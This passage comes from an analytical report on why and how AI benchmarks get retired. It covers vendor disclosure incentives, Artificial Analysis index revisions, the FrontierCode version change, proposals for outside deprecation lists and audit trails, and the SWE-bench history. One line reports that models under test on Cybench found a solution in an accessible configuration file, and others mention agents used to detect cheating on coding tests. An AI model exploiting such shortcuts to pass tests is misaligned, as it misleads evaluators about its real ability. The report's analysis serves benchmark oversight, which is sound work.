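Keeping the test secret lowers *q*. Suppose that when the questions are public, there is a 60% chance that somebody rechecks the answers and a 70% chance that the recheck reveals the fault. Then *q* is 42%, and the vendor should disclose. If the questions are secret, the chance of an outside recheck may be only 10%. *q* then falls to 7%, and silence is worth $2.44 million, almost five times as much as disclosure.

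Customers cannot take secrecy as a sign that a vendor is hiding faults, because it also guards against contamination. Secrecy can hide a wrong answer key or careless grading, but anyone can see from a leaderboard that the top scores have bunched together. If selling a test does discourage vendors from admitting its failure, those with secret tests should be more willing to admit saturation than faulty answers.

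Publishing the questions does not guarantee that anyone will check them. Eriksson and colleagues report that users of benchmarks rarely pay to replicate results, and that a proper check needs the original evaluation code and every detail of the set-up. One study they cite found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. Without such a script, a vendor that hides the failure of a public test may be almost as unlikely to be caught as one whose test is secret. Competitors could make exposure more likely. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that firms have a reason to test each other's products if exposing a violation gets the product banned. No comparable ban exists for a faulty AI benchmark, so a competitor would gain only the customers who left the vendor.

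A larger penalty can make silence more attractive if the money goes to the buyers. In Dye's 2017 model, a seller who is caught withholding information pays damages to the buyers. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, makes sellers disclose less often. This happens because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing (Dye 2015, a draft of the same article).

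This holds only while expected damages are smaller than the amount buyers overpaid. If the overpayment equals the vendor's $2.5 million gain from silence, expected damages reach it at the same 31%. Below that point, a promise of refunds could make silence more profitable by reassuring customers. This effect does not arise in the illustration, because the $8 million is mostly lost business, which compensates nobody.

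### Why a vendor might prefer not to look

The argument so far applies to a vendor that knows about the fault. Before an audit, the vendor doesn't know, and it can choose not to find out. In the 2017 article, Dye observes that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by avoiding learning anything.

Suppose an audit costs $0.2 million, a sound test earns $3.0 million, and the test has a 40% chance of a serious fault. The vendor loses $8 million if outsiders expose a fault it knew about, but $2 million if it didn't know, because customers are more forgiving. The table gives the average value of each option.

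| The vendor's course | Public test (42% chance of exposure) | Secret test (7% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, and disclose any fault | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |
| Audit, and hide any fault | $1.46 million | $2.58 million |
| Never audit | $2.66 million | $2.94 million |

Never auditing is the best choice in both columns, and the audit fee has little to do with why. For the public test, a vendor that audits and finds a fault must either disclose it or run a high risk of losing $8 million. A vendor that never audits avoids both, and if a fault comes to light, it can truthfully say it did not know. Managers can do this without deciding to deceive anyone, by repeatedly putting off the audit in favour of work that brings in money.

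The result depends heavily on how customers treat a vendor that never checked its test. If they punished it as harshly as one that had lied, not checking the public test would be worth $1.66 million, less than an honest audit. The audit becomes the better choice once the penalty for a fault the vendor didn't know about exceeds about $7.1 million. For the secret test, not checking remains best even at $8 million, because exposure is so unlikely.

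The table also assumes that a clean audit brings no new business, which is a serious omission because a vendor could advertise the result. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled firms that choose how much to test their products. In the model, firms did not disclose everything they learned, but they never tested too little. So the theory does not show that sellers in general avoid testing. AI test vendors would avoid it only if customers gave them little credit for a clean audit and readily forgave them for skipping one.

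### What the calculation leaves out

The illustration treats a vendor as one person who cares only about money. But the people who find errors in a test are usually researchers or engineers, and many would think it wrong to hide the errors. They may insist on a correction, or tell a friend at another company. If *q* counts only outsiders who recheck the questions, it understates the chance that an error known to ten employees will come out.

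Researchers may also benefit from publishing a careful correction even if their company loses sales, because a reputation for honesty can help them get their next job. But career concerns can discourage researchers from admitting a fault in a test they designed themselves. San Joaquin and colleagues expect owners to protect their prior work in this way, and this motive matters at universities as well as companies.

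Repeat customers give a vendor a financial reason to be honest. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable future sales. A company that sells subscriptions for years has more to lose from a scandal than one that sells a single report. The $8 million is a crude allowance for that potential loss. A well-established vendor might lose far more, while a start-up that will run out of cash in six months may care little about sales two years away.

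A vendor can also repair a test quietly and present the repair as an upgrade. Customers then get a better test, and the vendor keeps most of its income. This option makes both outright concealment and full admission less tempting.

### Evidence that would count against the view

A vendor's silence is not enough to show that selling a test discourages admitting its failure, because the vendor may have no failure to report or may never have checked. A fair study needs to establish when the vendor learned of each fault and when it told the public. It also needs to compare similar faults, since anyone can see saturation but only the owner may be able to see a wrong answer in a secret test.

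The strongest evidence against this argument would be a vendor announcing a serious fault in a secret test that it depends on for income, before any outsider suspected the fault. In the illustration, that vendor would give up about $2 million. A few such cases might reflect unusually honest managers, but a regular pattern would mean that the model omits something more important than the income it includes. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath in 2026 is weaker evidence because Epoch AI had little income at stake.

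The view would also be less plausible if vendors that depend on income from their tests paid for regular audits and promised in advance to publish the results. Those vendors could no longer say they didn't know that a test had stopped working.

The view would also fail if university teams and charities that earn nothing from their tests took just as long as vendors to report the same kinds of fault. Income could not then be the main cause of the delay. Pride, lack of staff or the low status of maintenance work would explain it better, and paying vendors differently would do little to speed up disclosure.

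## The case that competition makes vendors retire failed tests

Many vendors sell up-to-date comparisons of AI models, so a new test gives them a new product. They may retire old tests readily, because customers will not pay for scores that no longer tell the best models apart. A vendor that hesitates also risks having a competitor or customer expose the failure, and AI models have made such audits cheaper. However, a vendor with only one test and nothing to replace it has good reason to keep quiet when the test fails.

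### Selling the replacement

In the earlier illustration, the bookkeeping vendor earned $3.0 million by staying silent about a faulty answer key and $0.5 million by disclosing it. Suppose the vendor has a replacement ready that costs $0.4 million and keeps every customer. Disclosing the fault then earns it $2.6 million. If exposure still costs $8 million, silence pays only when the chance of exposure is below 5%, compared with 31% before. Even the vendor of a secret test, with a 7% chance of exposure, can now expect to earn more by disclosing.

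However, the vendor makes the same sales if it launches the new test without mentioning the old one's fault, and fewer people have a reason to recheck a test that is no longer sold. So if this argument is right, vendors with replacements will retire their tests promptly, but they may not explain why.

### What Artificial Analysis dropped from its index

Artificial Analysis has replaced most of its Intelligence Index since August 2025. The table is based on Artificial Analysis's published version history and leaves out versions that only added tests or adjusted the scoring. The reason for version 4.0 comes from VentureBeat, which noted that AI companies had long cited the three tests that version dropped in their marketing.

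| Version | Tests removed or replaced | Main additions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, August 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2025, IFBench (following instructions) | None in the version history |
| 4.0, January 2026 | MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics) | A move towards work that people are paid to do |
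| 4.1, June 2026 | IFBench, older versions of two tests of AI agents | New versions of both agent tests | IFBench was saturated, and the new versions were harder and more robust |
| 4.2, September 2026 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond was saturated |
| 4.3, September 2026 | τ³-Banking (customer service), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Broader and harder tasks |
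| 5.0, October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), the original Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond (a refined Humanity's Last Exam) | None in the list of removals |

Two of these removals are good evidence for the competitive view because neither test had a direct replacement ready. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that IFBench no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, and gave IFBench's share of the index to other kinds of task. It did much the same with GPQA Diamond in September. It continued to run both tests on new models and kept the scores available.

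The September announcement also shows a commercial reason to wait. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" through several major model launches. It then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5. Customers want a stable ranking while they compare new models, and developers want a familiar figure to advertise. Artificial Analysis has also sold developers support for their launches, including "independent validation". Nothing shows that these customers influenced the delay, but a vendor that sells both up-to-date tests and stable rankings can find that the two conflict.

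Artificial Analysis also didn't create IFBench or GPQA Diamond, so it admitted no mistake of its own by dropping them. Of the tests in the table's second column, it wrote only AA-LCR from scratch, though it adapted GDPval-AA from an OpenAI test.

AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of long documents and joined the index in August 2025. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 and announced, under the heading of better grading infrastructure, that it had corrected "errors and ambiguities in answer keys". The number of corrected keys, 16, appears in the methodology document. The corrections came after 13 months of use, on a test whose questions anyone could download. The test carried only 6% of the index's weight, so 16 wrong marks could lower a model's overall score by about one point. AA-LCR left the index less than eight weeks after the release of version 1.1.

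AA-Omniscience is harder to reconcile with the view that income discourages disclosure, because Artificial Analysis voluntarily admitted faults in a test it depends on. Most of the test's questions are secret, and it supplies 15% of the index. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions", removed others that were saturated or public, and added new ones. It said that scores fell by an average of two points, but not how many questions were faulty. However, the fault was apparently minor, and the company announced it together with the repaired version.

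### FrontierCode and the model that lost by it

Cognition, which sells the AI software-writing agent Devin and develops its own coding models, publishes a test on which it also competes. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) launched the first version on 8 June in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and set the standards a change had to meet for them to accept it. A model that breaks any essential requirement gets zero for the task. The best model scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks.

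By September Cognition was using version 1.1 in its advertising. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with its new model's score of 50.0%, "within one point" of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Less than seven weeks later, Cognition replaced the test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
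|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2, Cognition's own | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. Cognition could have waited or left SWE-2 out of the comparison, but it did neither. This supports the idea that a company gains more from being seen to have the hardest current test than from a good score on an old one.

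It is less clear that version 1.1 had stopped working. Its top score was only 54.6%, so models still had plenty of room to improve, but the leading models' scores were close together. The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues proposed comes to about 0.90 for version 1.1, at the edge of their highest band, and about 0.30 for version 2.0. The formula assumes that models either pass or fail each task, which fits FrontierCode's graded scores only loosely. If it used the number of tasks, 100, instead of the square root of that number, the index for version 1.1 would drop to 0.36. Cognition could defend replacing the test, but a vendor less eager to launch a new version could also have defended keeping it for another six months.

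Cognition's list of improvements includes a wider range of projects, stricter standards and larger tasks, but no fault in the old version. Cognition also reports that it audited the new tasks more rigorously and often found subtle problems in solutions from the original projects. Customers would want to know whether the same audit would find problems in version 1.1, because Artificial Analysis still uses that version in a separate index of coding agents.

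### Refreshing on a schedule

A test owner who replaces tasks regularly can avoid having to decide when a test has failed. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both replace tasks this way. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites for programming practice and contests, so it has a steady supply of new problems written by other people. Regular replacement also removes the stigma of retiring a question, because the owner drops old questions whether or not anything was wrong with them.

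Retiring tests could also be profitable. The bookkeeping vendor might sell a subscription that includes 100 new questions every quarter, so customers would be paying it to keep replacing its old ones. Data companies already market something similar. *How Custom Evaluation Benchmarks Beat Saturation* (Urs, 2026) promotes "continuous benchmark refreshes" on behalf of iMerit, which would be paid to do them.

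New questions help against contamination, but not if models have mastered that kind of question. LiveBench was among the most saturated tests in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026 despite the supply of new problems. Updates may also be too infrequent. In a conference poster, Zheng, Lin and colleagues argue that updates about two months apart can't keep up with AI agents, though they are promoting their own alternative.

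Replacing questions on a schedule can also make vendors less likely to disclose errors. Suppose the bookkeeping vendor finds that 12 of last quarter's questions had wrong answers. Those questions were about to be replaced anyway, so the vendor has little reason to announce the errors. Customers get a sound new set but never learn that their earlier scores were wrong, or how often the vendor makes mistakes.

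### Retiring a test too early

Vendors that profit from new tests may also replace old ones before they need to. The most visible problem is that old and new scores can't be compared. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its graders in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63. A month later, on version 4.3, the same model scored 51. A reader who compared the two scores would think the model had become much worse.

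Version 5 changed a more consequential comparison, the one between open models and the overall leader. Under version 4.3, the best model whose developer publishes its weights, or was about to, trailed the leader by three points. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points. Governments and companies deciding how much to rely on open models could draw very different conclusions from those two numbers. The older tests may have hidden a real difference, or the new selection may exaggerate it, and the headline scores alone are not enough to tell which.

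Vendors can reduce this problem by running the same models on both versions, as Cognition did. They can also publish a separate measure designed for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index for this purpose alongside version 5, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Both approaches take extra work, which a vendor has to keep up after interest in the launch fades.

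Harder tests also serve some customers badly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the leading model scored 63%, but most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. Someone choosing between two cheap models learns little from scores of 6% and 8%. An older test that the best models all score highly on might still show a difference between the two, so there is reason to keep running it after it leaves the main index.

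Making a test harder by discarding the questions that models can answer can also raise its share of faulty questions. For version 5, Artificial Analysis took the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2 and removed 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly on all five attempts. Suppose five of the original 70 had wrong answer keys. No model would reliably get those right, so they would all be among the 40 questions left, and the share of faulty questions would rise from 7% to 12.5%. The CritPt team had already reviewed and corrected its questions, which makes this less likely for CritPt. A vendor that trims a test without such a review may make it less accurate as well as harder.

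A replacement can also fail soon after people adopt it. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* retired a coding test that OpenAI had curated itself, and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had no successor of its own to sell, which further supports the view that organisations retire tests without one. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the newer test as giving "a clearer signal". OpenAI later investigated SWE-Bench Pro as well.

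Good replacement tests also take a long time to make. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the best models. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, and Cognition reports that each took a developer more than 40 hours. That is at least 5,280 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A vendor that cannot pay for this work is in the same position as one with no replacement for its test. In none of the cases above did such a vendor retire its main product. Artificial Analysis had other tests in its index, and OpenAI makes its money from models.

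### Exposure by competitors and customers

The second argument is that many companies use public tests and have reasons to check them, whether or not a replacement exists. A developer whose model scores badly will look for faults in the grader, and a competing vendor can win customers by finding them. Neutral organisations also check tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes to see whether passing SWE-bench Verified's automated grader meant that a change was good enough to accept.

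Human review on that scale is slow, and AI models can now do part of it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built an agent to read the logs of models taking SWE-Bench Pro and look for cheating. Cognition asks Devin to find ways to get full marks without doing the task. One of Cognition's automated audits found a security flaw in the original code behind a task.

In the earlier illustration, outsiders had a 60% chance of rechecking a public test and a 70% chance of finding the fault if they did. If cheap audits raise the chance of a recheck to 95%, the chance of exposure rises from 42% to about 67%, which gives a vendor who knows about a fault a stronger reason to disclose it. A vendor who has never checked is harder to persuade to audit, because never auditing the public test is still worth $2.47 million, compared with $2.0 million for an honest audit that costs nothing. Cheap audits would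 change this choice only if customers also became less forgiving of vendors who had not checked.

Lower costs hardly change the chance that outsiders will recheck a secret test, because they don't have the questions. Vendors are also making more of their tests secret. Tests with private questions or answers made up about 20% of the Intelligence Index in June 2026, 40% and then 45% in September, and 60% in October. Artificial Analysis wants to stop developers from gaming the index, which is a sound reason, but the change also prevents most potential auditors from checking the tests.

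Some outsiders do see private tasks. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs FrontierCode 2.0 itself, so it could notice a broken grader. It would then have to decide whether to criticise a test that makes up 15% of its own index. A vendor can also release a sample of its questions. Artificial Analysis published a new public subset of AA-Omniscience, calibrated so that models perform similarly on the public and private questions. If outsiders found errors in 4% of the public questions, they could reasonably suspect a similar rate in the private ones, unless the company had checked the public questions more carefully.

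Competitors also have a motive to exaggerate. Lu and colleagues promoted FrontierCode by criticising SWE-Bench Pro, and claimed that their own test had an "81% lower false positive rate". A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Elsewhere in the same announcement, they use the 81% figure for all misclassifications, including correct solutions that the grader rejects, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks".

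One of these claims can be true without the other. Suppose a competing grader accepts 20 of 100 wrong solutions and rejects 10 of 100 correct ones. A stricter grader accepts only four of the wrong ones, 80% fewer, but rejects 30 of the correct ones. It makes 34 errors, while the competing grader makes 30. Cognition keeps its tasks private, so outsiders cannot tell which version of its claim is true. It also cited METR's experiments as evidence against both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, although METR's review of the 296 changes covered only SWE-bench Verified.

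Customers can protect themselves by discounting what a vendor writes about a competitor's test. But if they do this routinely, a vendor that finds a real fault in a competitor's test will have trouble convincing them, and the test's owner will have less to fear from exposure.

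## The case for letting outside bodies retire tests

San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups retire a test themselves, because the test's owner may have a motive to keep quiet about a fault and a competitor has a motive to exaggerate one. They accept that owners usually know a test best and are the natural people to retire it. But some owners have abandoned their tests, which leaves nobody to issue a notice. Users and outside researchers may also be better placed to notice some faults, such as a task that no longer resembles real work.

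### What happened to withdrawn datasets

The proposal builds on an earlier one for datasets, the collections of images or text that people use to train and test models. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined six well-known datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down. Outsiders had publicly criticised all six, though the lead researcher behind one said he had stopped sharing it three years before the article criticising it appeared. Because the study covers prominent controversies, it cannot show how often creators act without pressure.

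Three of the six disappeared from their websites without explanation. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, which Microsoft deleted in 2019 after an investigation found that it included private individuals who had not consented. Microsoft told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". Within two months somebody had uploaded a copy elsewhere, and researchers went on to use the data hundreds of times in published papers. Tiny Images was the only dataset whose creators asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

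Another of the paper's examples is closer to a failed AI test. Up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image-recognition datasets, had duplicates among the training images. The researchers who found the duplicates published a corrected version, but others kept using the original. Luccioni and colleagues blame scattered hosting and poor communication.

Their remedy starts with a report by the dataset's creator. It gives the reasons for the withdrawal, a plan and timetable, a way to appeal, and rules for researchers who still need access. Conferences would then require authors to confirm that they had not used deprecated data. Each dataset would also have a digital object identifier, a reference that stays the same when the dataset's status changes. Only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had one. A leading conference or professional society would keep a central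 public record, where anyone could report a problem. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes a similar role for the websites that host datasets. They would keep a permanent page with the deprecation report after the data was removed.

Both schemes leave the creator to write the report. San Joaquin and colleagues let an outside body write it. They also expect benchmarks to be easier to retire than training data, because a developer can run a replacement test on a finished model without retraining it.

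### Seven grounds for deprecation

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring all or part of a test. The table applies them to the 500-question bookkeeping test and shows what outsiders could detect if the questions were secret.

| Ground | Example | What outsiders could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The leading models all score about 98% | Clear from published scores |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the answers | Little, because they cannot search for questions they have not seen |
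| Statistical bias | The right answer is zero for 300 companies, so a model that always answers zero scores 60% | Nothing, unless the vendor publishes how often each answer occurs |
| High error rate | The answer key is wrong for 60 questions | Very little |
| Obsolete task | Ordinary accounting software now does the whole calculation | Clear from a description of the test |
| Invalid assumptions | The test supplies every record in order, but real bookkeepers have to find them | Clear from a detailed description |
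| Semantic drift | The legal meaning of "small company" has changed | Possible if the vendor publishes its definitions |

The list has no numerical thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues compare it to case law, in which precedents build up, and expect people to add new grounds. A list-keeper could use the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues, but would have to defend its cut-off to any vendor that lost business as a result.

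The reason for retiring a test also affects how much of it to retire. Leaked questions or a few wrong answers call for partial deprecation, which removes the leaked questions, corrects the wrong answers and keeps the sound parts in use. An obsolete task or an invalid assumption usually calls for full deprecation, because correcting individual questions would not help.

### From assessment to public notice

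The procedure has three stages:

1. **Assessment.** The outside body regularly reviews scores, published criticism and feedback from users. It consults the test's owner where possible.
2. **Report.** The body publishes its evidence and states which parts of the test people should stop using, and from when. It also explains how to treat past results and names an alternative if one exists.
3. **Notice.** The body adds the test to a public deprecation list and writes directly to important users whose evaluations may no longer be valid.

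A test's owner can appeal a decision to retire it. The body has to name a contact person and set a timetable, and the owner can offer to repair the test instead. San Joaquin and colleagues also want independent experts to review decisions.

The paper illustrates the procedure with a university group whose test measures whether models can help people make controlled chemicals. A government safety institute tells the group that the test has problems, but the group has run out of money and nobody replies. After a fixed waiting period, the institute itself lists the test. In another version, the institute thinks the matter is urgent, so it lists the test before informing the group. The group appeals and adds the new compounds the institute asks for. The institute then changes its entry to direct readers to the repaired version.

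San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the European Commission's AI Office keep a list of retired tests. The office would start with tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons. Staff would check which tests developers cite in their model cards, the documents that describe a model and its results. They could also run the tests, study published criticism and consult experts. After listing a test, the office would notify national authorities, and developers selling the affected models in the EU would have to update their model cards by a deadline. For less urgent risks, the office could accredit other organisations to do the work.

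This plan does not rely on the vendor's honesty, because the legal duty falls on the developers who cite the test. A vendor that said nothing could still lose its customers. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that regulators could block access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks. That would be much harsher and could punish a developer for using a test that seemed sound at the time.

### Secret questions and a public design

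Outside review is hardest when the questions are secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's content secret to prevent contamination and publishing its design so that others can criticise it. The content is the questions, answer key, grading rule and formula for the final score. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

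Their model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board, which owns it, keeps current questions secret but publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Specialists in educational measurement also monitor how individual questions perform. NIST, which has no commercial stake in the results, tests face recognition in a similar way. It runs companies' software on images the companies have never seen, then publishes error rates and differences between demographic groups.

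Scale AI publishes less about the design of SEAL, its set of leaderboards with secret questions. Truong and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, because the training data that Scale AI sells may resemble the tasks on its tests. That would give its clients an advantage even if no question leaked. Scale AI planned to bring in outside reviewers.

An AI test is also harder to keep secret than an exam. A student remembers only a few questions, but a vendor that tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. Truong and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep replacing secret questions.

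Publishing a test's design would help outsiders spot obsolete tasks and invalid assumptions, but not errors in the answer key, which is kept secret. To find those errors, someone independent has to see the questions and the key in confidence.

A small sample can reveal a problem without showing how serious it is. Suppose 30 of the 500 bookkeeping questions have wrong answers. An inspector who checks 50 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If the inspector finds three, the best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. That result justifies checking the whole test, but it is too imprecise to decide whether to repair or retire it.

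### Audit trails

Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about AI coding tests, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Whoever publishes a score would have to explain alongside it how people had reviewed the test, what they had removed, and what they had done to limit leaks. The publisher would also disclose any requirements that the grader enforces but the task doesn't mention, and how uncertain the score is. If one part of the test is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for it.

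With an audit trail, readers can judge the evidence themselves, so nobody needs the power to retire a test. It would also cover tests that a public list couldn't usefully assess. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for giving too little detail even when it rejected a test. The company published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so others could not remove the bad tasks and recalculate the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have also continued to advertise their coding scores, with added footnotes about possible memorisation.

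Vendors with the worst tests have the least reason to follow this rule. But if most vendors published audit trails, customers could treat a missing one as a warning. A standard trail would also show whether anyone had checked the test, so a vendor could no longer leave open the possibility that it had never looked.

### What official bodies ask for

No official body appears to publish a list of deprecated AI tests. The guidance governments issued in 2026 is mostly advice to people who run tests, and it does not require test owners to report when their tests stop working.

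CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes the practices as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. In August, NIST published another draft, on assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, and invited comments until October (NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)).

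Ten governments and public bodies, including the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, also work together on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network advises third-party evaluators to check whether a test is saturated, consider the risk of contamination and read the questions where possible. Evaluators who find a problem should document it and decide whether to rerun part of the test, but the network does not ask them to tell the test's owner or the public. Several evaluators could therefore find the same wrong answer in a test without the owner or one another knowing. The guidance also doesn't cover how to build a test, so it offers owners little.

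A footnote in the same document mentions a firmer rule, in an appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that sets three conditions for model evaluations. Roughly, the scores must reflect the model's ability and not a flaw in the test (internal validity), the findings must hold outside the test (external validity), and others must be able to repeat them (reproducibility). A developer that knew a test had a faulty answer key would struggle to show that it met these conditions. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to drop failed tests, but they could do so without announcing that the tests had failed.

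NIST has also begun to act as a neutral host for tests from outside organisations. Under the programme described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), these organisations supply secret data and a task, and NIST runs models on them and publishes the scores. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and may grow to hundreds. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar results on new tasks. Because NIST holds the data, it is well placed to find and report faults. The road map describes how NIST will add tests but has no procedure for retiring them.

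Officials have sometimes disclosed their own mistakes without such a procedure. NIST reported that during CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models had found a solution in a configuration file they could open.

A voluntary commitment can also become legally binding. Luccioni and colleagues point out that if a company publicly promises to follow their deprecation procedure, the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can generally enforce that promise under laws against deceptive advertising. A test vendor that broke a similar promise might face the same consequences.

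### Objections to outside deprecation

Two audits suggest that outsiders can know enough about a public test to retire it, though critics can reasonably doubt this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that looks for hidden requirements in coding tests, such as a file name that the grader expects but the task never mentions. It found them in 25 of the 98 graded tasks in the SWE-Milestone test. The parts of the test with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

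Automated audits also make mistakes. About 11% of the program's flags were wrong on examples that Ding had set aside to check it. An outside body that relied on such a program would need to let owners contest the results.

The objection is much stronger for secret tests. San Joaquin and colleagues do not propose letting an outside body demand the secret questions, so it would depend on the owner's cooperation. Their framework therefore works best for public tests, which competitors and researchers can already check.

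Official lists may also be too slow. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a sample notice in which a public institution partly deprecates the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. The faults it lists are real, but the timetable is invented. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a real notice would have been recommending a retired test within about three months. Ganhotra reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so an annual review could miss most of a test's useful life.

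One reply is to publish an urgent warning first and hear the appeal later, as the institute does in the chemical example. Even a late notice has some value, because people keep using old tests and citing old scores. A researcher who found MS-Celeb-1M on a file-sharing site in 2021 could still have benefited from a notice written in 2019. Late notices are much less useful to a company choosing between this month's models.

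List-keepers are also likely to be lobbied. A developer whose model leads a ranking will want the test kept in use, while a competing vendor will want it listed. San Joaquin and colleagues acknowledge that outside bodies have differing motives, and propose published evidence, stated reasons and a right of appeal. These safeguards make a bad decision easier to spot, but appeals favour owners who can afford them. A company with lawyers and engineers could contest a listing for months, while the university group in the example lost its case because nobody was left to answer the letter. A list might then contain many neglected academic tests and few commercial ones, even if both had similar faults.

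A test can be useless for one purpose and sound for another. When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, scores within individual projects shifted but the overall ranking held up. Someone choosing between two coding agents could still use the ranking, but the scores could mislead someone like the engineering director in Ganhotra's article, who sees 70% on a coding test and reorganises a team around the model.

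San Joaquin and colleagues deal with this by making each deprecation list specific to a context. An entry for SWE-Milestone could warn against using its scores to judge whether an agent is ready for work, but still allow using them to compare agents. This would be more accurate than simply labelling the test "deprecated", but it would give a vendor more room to argue that its customers' use was still acceptable.

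## Who reported the failures of the SWE-bench coding tests

The SWE-bench coding tests are the best-documented case of AI tests failing, because academics, competing vendors, AI developers and the tests' makers have all published evidence about them. Researchers and ordinary users usually noticed a fault first, and the makers gave a full public account between two weeks and 16 months later.

A Princeton-led team released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs unit tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model cannot see any of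 these tests.

Tests of this design take little work to create because the project's developers have already written the bug report, a working fix (the reference solution) and the unit tests. But the developers wrote these for one another, so the bug report sometimes omits a detail that the unit tests require. The reference solution is also on the public web.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

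OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI judged that this version had a "relatively low error rate", although it mostly measured small repairs. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%.

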